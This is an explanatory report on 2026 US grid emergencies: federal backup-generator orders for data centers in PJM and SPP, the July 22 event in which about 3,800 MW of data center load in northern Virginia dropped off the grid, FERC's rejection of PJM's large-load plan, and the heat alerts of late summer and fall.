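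Bryson's June 27 *Request for Emergency Order Under Federal Power Act, Section 202(c)* (2026) sought the summer's second backup order and defined large loads as sites with a peak of at least 50 MW. Bryson also wanted the order to make clear that utilities could disconnect a site from grid power to carry it out. The extended version of the order, the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-33A* (2026), lets PJM call on utilities to implement it but doesn't mention disconnection. It exempts generators that serve hospitals, 911 call centers, water treatment plants, military sites and similar critical facilities.

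It isn't clear how much load PJM could move this way. The Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Secures Grid Across 17 States Amid Period of Hot Weather* (2026) estimates that more than 35 GW of unused backup generation is available nationwide, but gives no regional figures. In June, PJM was still looking for ways to improve its records of which large users have generators.

### The warnings of July 2 and 3

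At 5:32 p.m. on July 2, PJM issued its first Warning of the summer, 23 minutes before measured load peaked. The Warning covered the Mid-Atlantic and Dominion, and PJM told large users there to be ready to switch to backup generators within 15 minutes. PJM had already called on its demand response and had few other ways to get more power into the area around Washington. It lifted the Warning that evening without issuing an Action. Friday's Warning, for Dominion alone, also ended without an Action.

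Conditions during Thursday's evening peak "nearly compelled" PJM to use the backup generators, according to the extended order, which cites PJM's own request for more time. PJM had a reason to stress the danger in that request, but its log supports the account. It had already issued a Warning, the last step before an Action.

PJM issued the Warning as a "transmission security" measure, meant for when lines can't bring enough power into an area. It therefore doesn't contradict the Ohio manufacturers' figures, which cover reserves across the whole region.

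The extension was more of a precaution, since PJM expected demand of only about 140 GW on both July 4 and 5. Wright approved a four-day extension, one day longer than PJM had requested.

### Whether PJM or SPP used the power

Neither operator moved data centers to backup generators in July, and almost certainly neither did in August. Both told Hoplamazian in late July that they had not used their authority to do so (*Power grids can't handle AI boom as summer heat triggers emergency orders*). Hanson found that PJM did not go beyond a warning in early July, and PJM's log through July 28 lists two Warnings and no Action.

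The dates of the federal orders are the best evidence for August. PJM can use its procedure only while an order is in force, and it appears to have had none between July 21 and September 1. SPP's last order ran until August 3, a few days after SPP told Hoplamazian it had not used the authority. SPP had nothing more serious than advisories in effect at the time, well short of the level 3 emergency the order was meant for.

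Hoplamazian counts six backup authorizations for the two grids from May to late July, including extensions, but none led to an instruction to switch to backup generators. The authorizations show how often the operators thought a level 3 emergency was possible, though requests had also become easier to make because PJM now had a procedure and the department had shown it would approve them.

### The diesel generators of July 3

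Some data centers did run diesel generators during the heat wave, but under a different program. On July 3, dark smoke rose over a Digital Realty data center in Ashburn, Virginia, as the temperature reached 102°F. The company told reporters it had started its generators as part of PJM's demand response program, according to Business Insider's *Dark smoke rose above a Virginia data center* (2026). Other large electricity users did the same.

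This arrangement works differently from the federal order, but people could easily confuse the two because PJM had a backup Warning in force for the same area that evening.

| | Paid demand response | Federal backup order |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Customers who signed up | Any large user with backup generators, apart from exempt sites |
| Notice | 30, 60 or 120 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Pollution rules | The generator's permit applies | Running hours don't count toward annual limits |
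| Payment | Paid in advance for being available | No capacity payment, but owners can seek to recover costs |
| When PJM calls | Before or during level 2 | Just before or during level 3 |
| Use in early July | July 2 and 3 | None |

Data centers make up about 5 percent of the customers enrolled in PJM's demand response, Business Insider reported. If they also provided 5 percent of the cuts PJM expected on July 3, that would be about 250 MW. The true figure could be quite different, because a data center uses far more power than most customers and may offer only part of its load.

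The low share may explain why PJM wanted the federal order. Many data center owners don't want to give up grid power for a payment that is small compared with the value of their computing. The order would apply to those who never signed up.

### The case for and against the orders

Wright argues that the country already has these generators and should use them before anyone loses power. Ari Peskoe, director of Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative, told Hoplamazian that the orders are "probably a win-win". Data centers may have to pay to run their generators, but they help avoid outages and the bad publicity that would follow if homes lost power while data centers stayed on.

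The case for switching data centers to backup generators is strong in a real level 3 emergency, when the alternative is to cut off homes in extreme heat. A data center that switches has no grid to fall back on if a generator fails, but a household without power is worse off, especially if someone there is old or ill.

The department also says power outages cost Americans $44 billion a year. That figure is less relevant because storms and equipment failures on local lines cause most outages, and moving a data center to its generators would not prevent those.

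The main objection is local pollution. Diesel generators usually emit more than the grid power they replace, and in northern Virginia many of them stand close together and near homes. They also emit nitrogen oxides, which help form ozone, especially on hot, still days. Elena Schlossberg, an activist in the region, told Business Insider that running the grid on diesel was becoming normal.

Some states exempt backup generators from parts of their pollution rules, partly because they expect the generators to run rarely. The Center for Progressive Reform thinks states may need to reconsider these exemptions if grid operators come to rely on the generators.

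So far, this objection is mostly about what could happen. The backup orders caused no pollution in July because nobody ran a generator under them. The extra emissions came from power plants that exceeded their limits and from customers in paid demand response programs. A state that wanted to reduce diesel smoke on hot days would therefore have to look at demand response permits first.

Junbo Zhao, who studies power systems at Dartmouth, argues that the orders are not a long-term solution. He told Hoplamazian that the grid needs more generation, technology that relieves congested lines, and better coordination between operators and data centers. Most supporters would agree, since both PJM and the department describe the orders as a last resort. But an emergency measure that is cheap and always available could make it easier to put off building plants and lines.

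Peskoe also said the orders confirm that data centers are significantly raising demand. Data centers are doing so in general, but the orders are weak evidence of it. Data centers are large and have backup generators, so an operator would ask them to switch to those generators even if air conditioning had caused the whole shortage.

### PJM's plan to cut new data centers first

PJM also wanted a permanent rule, which it called "connect and manage", for new data centers that bring no power supply of their own. They could connect without waiting for new power plants, but PJM would cut their power before other customers' when the grid was short.

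PJM changed the plan several times in 2026, and by June it had dropped the idea of ordering the cuts itself. PJM's *CIFP Connect & Manage* (2026) instead proposed a registry of large loads that states could use to set their own priorities for cuts. PJM said this would achieve the same goals while avoiding "unnecessary litigation". States regulate sales to retail customers, so a PJM rule about which customers lose power was open to challenge.

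PJM's Independent Market Monitor (2026) objected that PJM was disclaiming responsibility and leaving the risk to the states. It expected new data centers without matching generation to lead to power cuts of unpredictable timing and length. In its view, utilities' existing methods for cutting load were too broad to single out the data centers that had brought no supply.

In July, PJM's board proposed a registry of new customers with a peak demand of at least 50 MW, according to E&E News' *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*. From June 2027, PJM could cut grid power to those without their own generation before it called its pre-emergency demand response, and it would pay them for the cuts. On a day like July 2, any cuts would come before 11:30 a.m., six hours earlier than the backup Warning. Data centers would have to expect cuts on many more days under such a rule than under the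 federal orders.

PJM filed its plan, called the Interim Resource Adequacy Service, with federal regulators on August 13, the American Public Power Association reported. It would apply to large loads that enter service after June 1, 2027, according to Power Magazine. In a shortage, PJM would tell each area to cut demand in proportion to its new large loads that lack matching generation. States and local utilities would choose which customers had to reduce their use, as Data Center Frontier's *PJM's New Data Center Power Equation* explains.

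In October, the federal regulator FERC rejected most of PJM's large load interconnection plan. The commission found that the plan intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory, according to Howland's *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (2026). FERC kept two small pieces, Marcellus Drilling News' *Strike Two* (2026) reported. Ten days earlier, FERC had frozen PJM's plan for an emergency auction to buy power for data centers.

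PJM had given up direct control to avoid a dispute over state powers, but it lost on that issue anyway. The market monitor had criticized the June version of the plan for leaving too much to the states. A new plan would have to satisfy FERC on jurisdiction and still make clear to data centers when they could lose power.

The charge of discrimination may be just as hard to answer. Under PJM's plan, a data center that opened in July 2027 could lose power before an identical one next door that opened in May, even though both would add the same amount to demand on a hot evening.

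In November, PJM proposed a different change, which would study requests to connect large loads and new power plants in a single one-year review, according to Howland (2026) in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. That could match new demand with new supply sooner, but it would not by itself settle who loses power first in a shortage.

### How 3,800 MW left the grid on July 22

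Just before 8 a.m. on Wednesday, July 22, data centers in PJM's territory switched to backup power without warning. The event was unrelated to any shortage of power in hot weather. PJM's load was about 100 GW at the time, more than 60 GW below the July 2 peak.

It began on a 230-kilovolt line in Ashburn, when one of the two wires in a bundle pulled out of the metal sleeve that held it. Dominion's preliminary explanation is that badly tightened bolts made the sleeve overheat. Protective equipment correctly cut off the fault within two to three cycles of the current, or about a twentieth of a second.

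The table follows the timeline that Dominion presented with Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*.

| Time on July 22 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:56:09 a.m. | The line opens, reconnects automatically and opens again |
| 7:56:33 | Data centers drawing 2,970 MW leave the grid |
| 7:57:25 to 7:57:30 | The last attempts to reconnect the line fail |
| 7:57:40 | Data centers drawing another 1,099 MW leave |
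| 7:57:40 to 7:59:55 | Equipment that raises voltage switches off, and equipment that lowers it switches on |
| By 8:06 | PJM's power balance is back within limits |

Dominion puts the total at 3,869 MW, while PJM's load fell by 3,779 MW. The two waves add up to slightly more than either figure. The times also differ, as PJM's readings show the whole drop by 7:56:45, almost a minute before Dominion's second wave. Some data centers may have returned between the waves, or the two companies' meters may record changes with different delays. By any of these figures, this was PJM's largest event of its kind, about two and a half times the size of those in July 2024 and February 2025.

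PJM lost 3.8 percent of its load, but Dominion's area lost 22 percent within about a minute.

### Why frequency and voltage rose

Power plants can't reduce their output the instant customers disconnect, so the surplus energy speeds up the generators and raises the grid's frequency. On July 22 the frequency reached 60.092 cycles a second, compared with the normal 60.

The change in frequency was small because thousands of generators across the Eastern Interconnection absorbed the surplus. PJM's exports rose from about 2,100 to 5,300 MW within 30 seconds, though nobody had bought the extra power. A much larger loss of demand could raise frequency enough for generators to disconnect to avoid damage, which could then leave the grid with too little power.

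Utilities connect devices called capacitors to offset the voltage drop on heavily loaded lines. When thousands of megawatts of load suddenly disconnect, the drop shrinks while the capacitors keep adding their boost, so the voltage rises. Lines that carry little power also raise the voltage.

PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event* attributes the second wave to the higher voltage, which led more data centers to leave the grid, so each departure can make the next more likely. Capacitors then switched off, operators connected reactors to lower the voltage, and nearby power plants adjusted to absorb some of the excess.

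PJM told plants to produce less and brought its imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, well under the 30 that NERC's standard allows. The data centers returned to the grid within half an hour, and no serious harm followed.

The effect of the same event on the evening of July 2 is harder to judge. Losing 3,800 MW of load would have eased the shortage around Washington at first. But PJM would have had to lower plants' output to steady the grid, then raise it again when the data centers reconnected, at a time when it had few spare plants.

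The event suggests that the federal backup orders could work. Data centers in northern Virginia can evidently move at least 3,800 MW to their own power in a couple of minutes, about twice what PJM expects from a voltage reduction. The event doesn't show whether their generators could carry that load for a whole evening. An orderly switch would also have to happen in stages.

### Why the data centers left

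Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, blamed the data centers' settings. He said the line's protection had worked correctly and the data centers were "too sensitive" and disconnected too early.

*3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Power Magazine, 2026), by Amazon Web Services engineer Shalin Savalia, gives a fuller explanation based on NERC's investigation of the July 2024 event. A faulty line often reconnects automatically several times, because many faults, such as a branch touching a wire, clear on their own. Each failed attempt causes another dip in voltage. In the 2024 event, there were six dips in 82 seconds.

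Many data centers had equipment that counted such dips and, after three within a minute, typically switched the site to backup power until someone reconnected it by hand. About 1.26 GW of load left the grid on the third dip and did not return for hours. Savalia concludes that this happened because utilities and data centers had never coordinated their settings, not because the equipment was too sensitive.

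Nobody has shown that this counting caused the losses in 2026. Dominion found that the data centers disconnected during attempts to reconnect the line, which fits Savalia's explanation. Their return within half an hour fits it less well, unless staff had become faster at reconnecting them. Savalia's employer runs many data centers, though he writes in a personal capacity and wants the industry to change its settings.

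If the equipment is too sensitive, data centers need to tolerate deeper or longer voltage dips. If the problem is coordination, utilities also have to tell data centers how often and how quickly their lines reconnect.

### The reliability standards that followed

On July 16, six days before the event, FERC ordered NERC to write the first mandatory reliability standards for "computational loads", which include data centers and cryptocurrency mines, and to file them by December 31, 2026. Such sites had not been subject to NERC's standards, although they could change the grid's balance of supply and demand by more than the failure of a large power plant would.

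Wharton expects the first standards to cover the conditions for connecting to the grid and the technical data that planners need, including how a site behaves when voltage dips. These standards won't stop a repeat of July 22. Rules on how long a data center must stay connected during a dip are due in 2027, Utility Dive reported. Texas already has such a rule for new sites, and PJM is considering its own.

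The drafts also differ on which sites to include. A draft that Wharton presented in August would register sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kilovolts or more, while Savalia describes a threshold of 20 MW at 60 kilovolts. The lower threshold would include many smaller data centers, which matter because dozens of them can respond to the same dip at once.

David Souder, who heads system operations at PJM, said the requirements need to be in place before the load connects. Much of the load in northern Virginia is already connected. Savalia expects that some existing sites can change their settings, while others will need new equipment or designs that take several years.

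## The August alerts and the heat wave of August 31–September 3

Outside Texas, August was much calmer than July. SPP kept a precautionary advisory from July in place for a few more days. For most of the month, PJM issued only Hot Weather Alerts, its mildest summer notice. A heat wave that began on August 31 led PJM to issue level 1 alerts for September 1, 2 and 3. Demand stayed well below July's, and PJM called on demand response only once, in part of its territory.

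### PJM in August

On August 6, PJM issued a Hot Weather Alert for August 9 to 11 in the Mid-Atlantic and Dominion areas, where it expected humid weather with temperatures around 90°F or higher. PJM Inside Lines' *Hot Weather Alert Issued for Aug. 9-11* (2026) gave forecast peaks of 136.0 GW for Sunday, 146.5 GW for Monday and 144.0 GW for Tuesday. Monday's forecast, the highest of the three, was below the 149.7 GW that PJM had served on June 30 without a level 1 alert.

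The alert ended at 11:59 p.m. on August 11. PJM's August operations log shows no stronger region-wide measure on those days, and no Maximum Generation Alert, low-voltage alert or call on demand response up to August 28 (PJM, 2026). The log does not include daily peaks.

On August 20, PJM scheduled a half-hour test of a 5 percent voltage reduction across the whole region. In an emergency, a voltage reduction is one of the last steps before rotating outages.

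The log also lists 26 Post-Contingency Local Load Relief Warnings that PJM issued in those four weeks, 19 of them for the same line at Gainesville in northern Virginia, in Dominion's area. PJM issued those 19 on 18 different days, including eleven in a row, and each time it had neither generation nor switching available as a remedy.

Eight of the 19 warnings lasted past midnight, including two that began on a weekend. Offices are closed by then and air conditioners use less power, so the late hours suggest a load that runs all night, such as data centers. PJM doesn't give the cause, and repairs on a neighboring line could also have pushed more power onto this one.

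### The other operators in August

SPP's western area was due to stay under July's Conservative Operations Advisory, a step below level 1, through August 5, according to the American Public Power Association.

In the Northeast, PJM's log records sudden failures rather than shortages. PJM shared reserves four times in August, for less than half an hour each time. The failures included the Millstone 2 reactor in Connecticut on August 3 and, on August 19, the Champlain Hudson line, which was carrying 1,250 MW into New York City. Texas had two evenings of tight supply late in the month but no emergency.

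When the heat returned, MISO warned of tight conditions and raised its reserve requirement to prepare for plant failures and congested lines. It forecast a peak of about 121 GW for Wednesday, September 2, according to Insurance Journal's *Blackout Risk Rises as Heat Wave Stresses Largest US Electric Grids* (2026). That was slightly above the 120 GW peak of its mid-July emergency. The article mentions no declared emergency, but it covers only the hours before Wednesday's peak.

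The evidence for MISO and SPP is thinner than for PJM, and either may have issued other advisories in August.

### Forecasts and alerts for the last heat wave

On Friday, August 28, PJM issued a Hot Weather Alert for its whole region from Monday, August 31, through Wednesday, September 2. It later extended the alert twice, and the alert expired at 11:59 p.m. on September 4.

The table compares PJM's forecasts with its hourly peaks. The first forecasts come from PJM Inside Lines' *Hot Weather Alert Issued for Aug. 31 Through Sept. 2* (2026), and the rest from PJM's daily updates.

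| Day | Forecast on August 28 (GW) | Forecast on August 31 (GW) | Last forecast (GW) | Hourly peak (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 31 | 148.7 | – | – | Below 152.8 |
| September 1 | 153.6 | 150.9 | – | 152.5 |
| September 2 | 155.8 | 156.0 | 143.2 | 141.5 |
| September 3 | – | 156.1 | 152.5 | Below 152.8 |
| September 4 | – | – | 146.3 | Below 152.8 |

*PJM Reviews September Hot Weather Operations* (2026), an October review from PJM Inside Lines, puts the heat wave's highest load at about 152.8 GW, at 5:30 p.m. on September 1. Load on the other three days was therefore no higher than that.

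PJM issued the first Maximum Generation Alert on August 31, for the next day. A second was in force on September 2. That day, PJM issued a third for September 3, when it expected load to climb back above 152 GW. On September 3, it extended only the Hot Weather Alert, so the level 1 Maximum Generation Alerts ended that night.

### What PJM used on September 1

PJM called on pre-emergency demand response at 5:15 p.m. on September 1 and kept it in effect until 10 p.m., according to PJM's *Posting 105472* (2026). It called only customers who need 60 or 120 minutes' notice, so their cuts were due at 6:15 and 7:15 p.m., after load had peaked at 5:30. PJM wanted the cuts for the evening, when solar output was fading. The sun sets about an hour earlier in Washington on September 1 than on July 2, so solar output fades closer to the afternoon peak.

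The call covered five of PJM's roughly 20 utility areas. Three were Baltimore, Washington and Dominion, where power lines again limited how much power could flow in. The other two were ComEd, around Chicago, and American Electric Power, whose area stretches from Michigan to Virginia. PJM was exporting power to hotter regions to its south and west at the time, which may explain why it also wanted cuts in those two areas.

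PJM also received a federal order that night, in force through September 8, that gave it the same powers over pollution limits and backup generators as in July. In *Posting 105480* (2026), PJM told plant owners that for September 3 it needed the plants listed in the order, but it did not instruct them to run at full output. It sent a similar notice for September 4. PJM did not use the backup generators.

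### The Energy Department's warning

The Energy Department said the order would help steady the Mid-Atlantic grid and make blackouts less likely. Insurance Journal led its report with the risk of blackouts.

This warning is weak evidence of how likely blackouts were. Wright can issue such an order only after finding that an emergency exists, so his announcement was bound to stress the danger. The department was also responding to a request PJM made that day, when PJM still expected demand of about 156 GW on both September 2 and 3.

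Storms then cooled the region on September 2. Load peaked at 141.5 GW, more than 14 GW below the forecast made two days earlier and lower than on June 29, when July's heat wave was still building. The order was a reasonable precaution given the forecast, but the cooler weather removed most of the risk within a day.

### Weather and supply compared with July

The table counts the days on which PJM's alerts applied, rather than the days on which PJM issued them.

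| PJM | July 1–28 | August | September 1–4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days under a Hot Weather Alert | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Days at level 1 or higher | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Days at level 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Days with demand response | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Highest load (GW) | 162.7 | 148.7 (forecast) | 152.8 |

PJM's July log lists five level 1 alerts, for July 1, 2, 3, 15 and 16, although the summary at the top gives the total as six. Local load relief warnings fell from 102 in July to 26 in August. Both logs end on the 28th of the month.

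Weather accounted for most of the difference between July 2 and September 1. Before customer cuts, demand was 15.4 GW lower on September 1. Plant outages were at most 15.5 GW, compared with 18.4 GW at the July 2 peak, so better plant performance contributed only about 3 GW. Data centers can't account for the lower demand, because they run in September much as they do in July.

Together, these changes should have given PJM about 18 GW more room than on July 2, yet it still called on demand response. Exports used up some of that room. According to PJM's review, congested lines also "bottled" generation in some areas, so plants there had spare power but could not deliver it where PJM needed it.

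### Heat in the maintenance season

Owners of power plants and transmission lines schedule long repairs for spring and fall, when mild weather normally keeps demand low. In PJM, the fall repair season runs from mid-September to early December. A plant under repair can't produce power. When a line is under repair, its power shifts to other lines, which can then be unable to carry all the output of the plants still running. Hot weather during repair season can therefore strain the grid at a level of demand it would handle easily in July.

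Plant maintenance explains little of the strain on September 1, because the maintenance season had barely begun and outages were lower than in early July. The effect of maintenance is much clearer in two later alerts.

PJM issued a Maximum Generation Alert for September 17, although the forecast peak was only 133.4 GW. More than 35 GW of generation was due to be offline for planned work, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Issues Maximum Generation Alert for Sept. 17* (2026). Load reached just under 127 GW, and PJM again used demand response, starting earlier in the day than on September 1.

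The next alert covered October 13 and 14, when PJM expected peaks of about 112 and 113 GW. PJM Inside Lines' *Operations Update* (2026) reported that about 61 GW of generation was out. PJM called on demand response on October 13 and took back power it had sold to neighbors without a firm commitment to deliver it.

PJM's outage percentages imply a total capacity of about 183 GW. The last row of the table is that figure minus outages and peak load.

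| | July 2 | September 1 | September 17 | October 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak load (GW) | 168.2, before cuts | 152.8 | 127 | 112.4 (forecast) |
| Plant outages (GW) | 18.4 | Up to 15.5 | 37.9 (September 18) | About 61 |
| Share of capacity out | 10% | 8.5% | 21% | 33% |
| Capacity left over (GW) | −4 | 15 | 18 | 10 |

Demand on October 13 was about 56 GW lower than on July 2, but outages were 43 GW higher, offsetting roughly three quarters of the difference. July 2 was still the tightest of the four days. The last row is only a rough guide because it leaves out reserve requirements, trade with neighbors, congested lines and the evening loss of solar output. These factors can justify an alert even when there is an apparent surplus of 15 GW.

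PJM can recall plants from maintenance outages, as it did in June. Owners schedule planned outages further ahead, and under a Maximum Generation Alert PJM only asks them how soon those plants could return. A plant with a disassembled turbine may need days or weeks.

A grid operator can also underestimate demand when it recalls maintenance outages. On May 14, PJM recalled outages ahead of hot weather and forecast a peak of 128.9 GW for May 19, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Issues Hot Weather Alerts for May 18–19* (2026). Load reached 136.2 GW, more than 7 GW above the forecast. Dajewski told PJM's operating committee afterward that risk was appearing in the outage season as reserves declined.

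PJM gives two reasons for the squeeze. Bryson said in October that unseasonable weather was leaving fewer days for repairs and construction. PJM also said in its review that demand is growing faster than new generation, so each plant under repair leaves a bigger gap. Data centers' steady load widens that gap.

According to PJM Inside Lines, Dajewski said of the outages, "We can't simply defer them indefinitely." Repairs that owners postpone during a warm week in October have to fit into the weeks left before winter demand rises in December.
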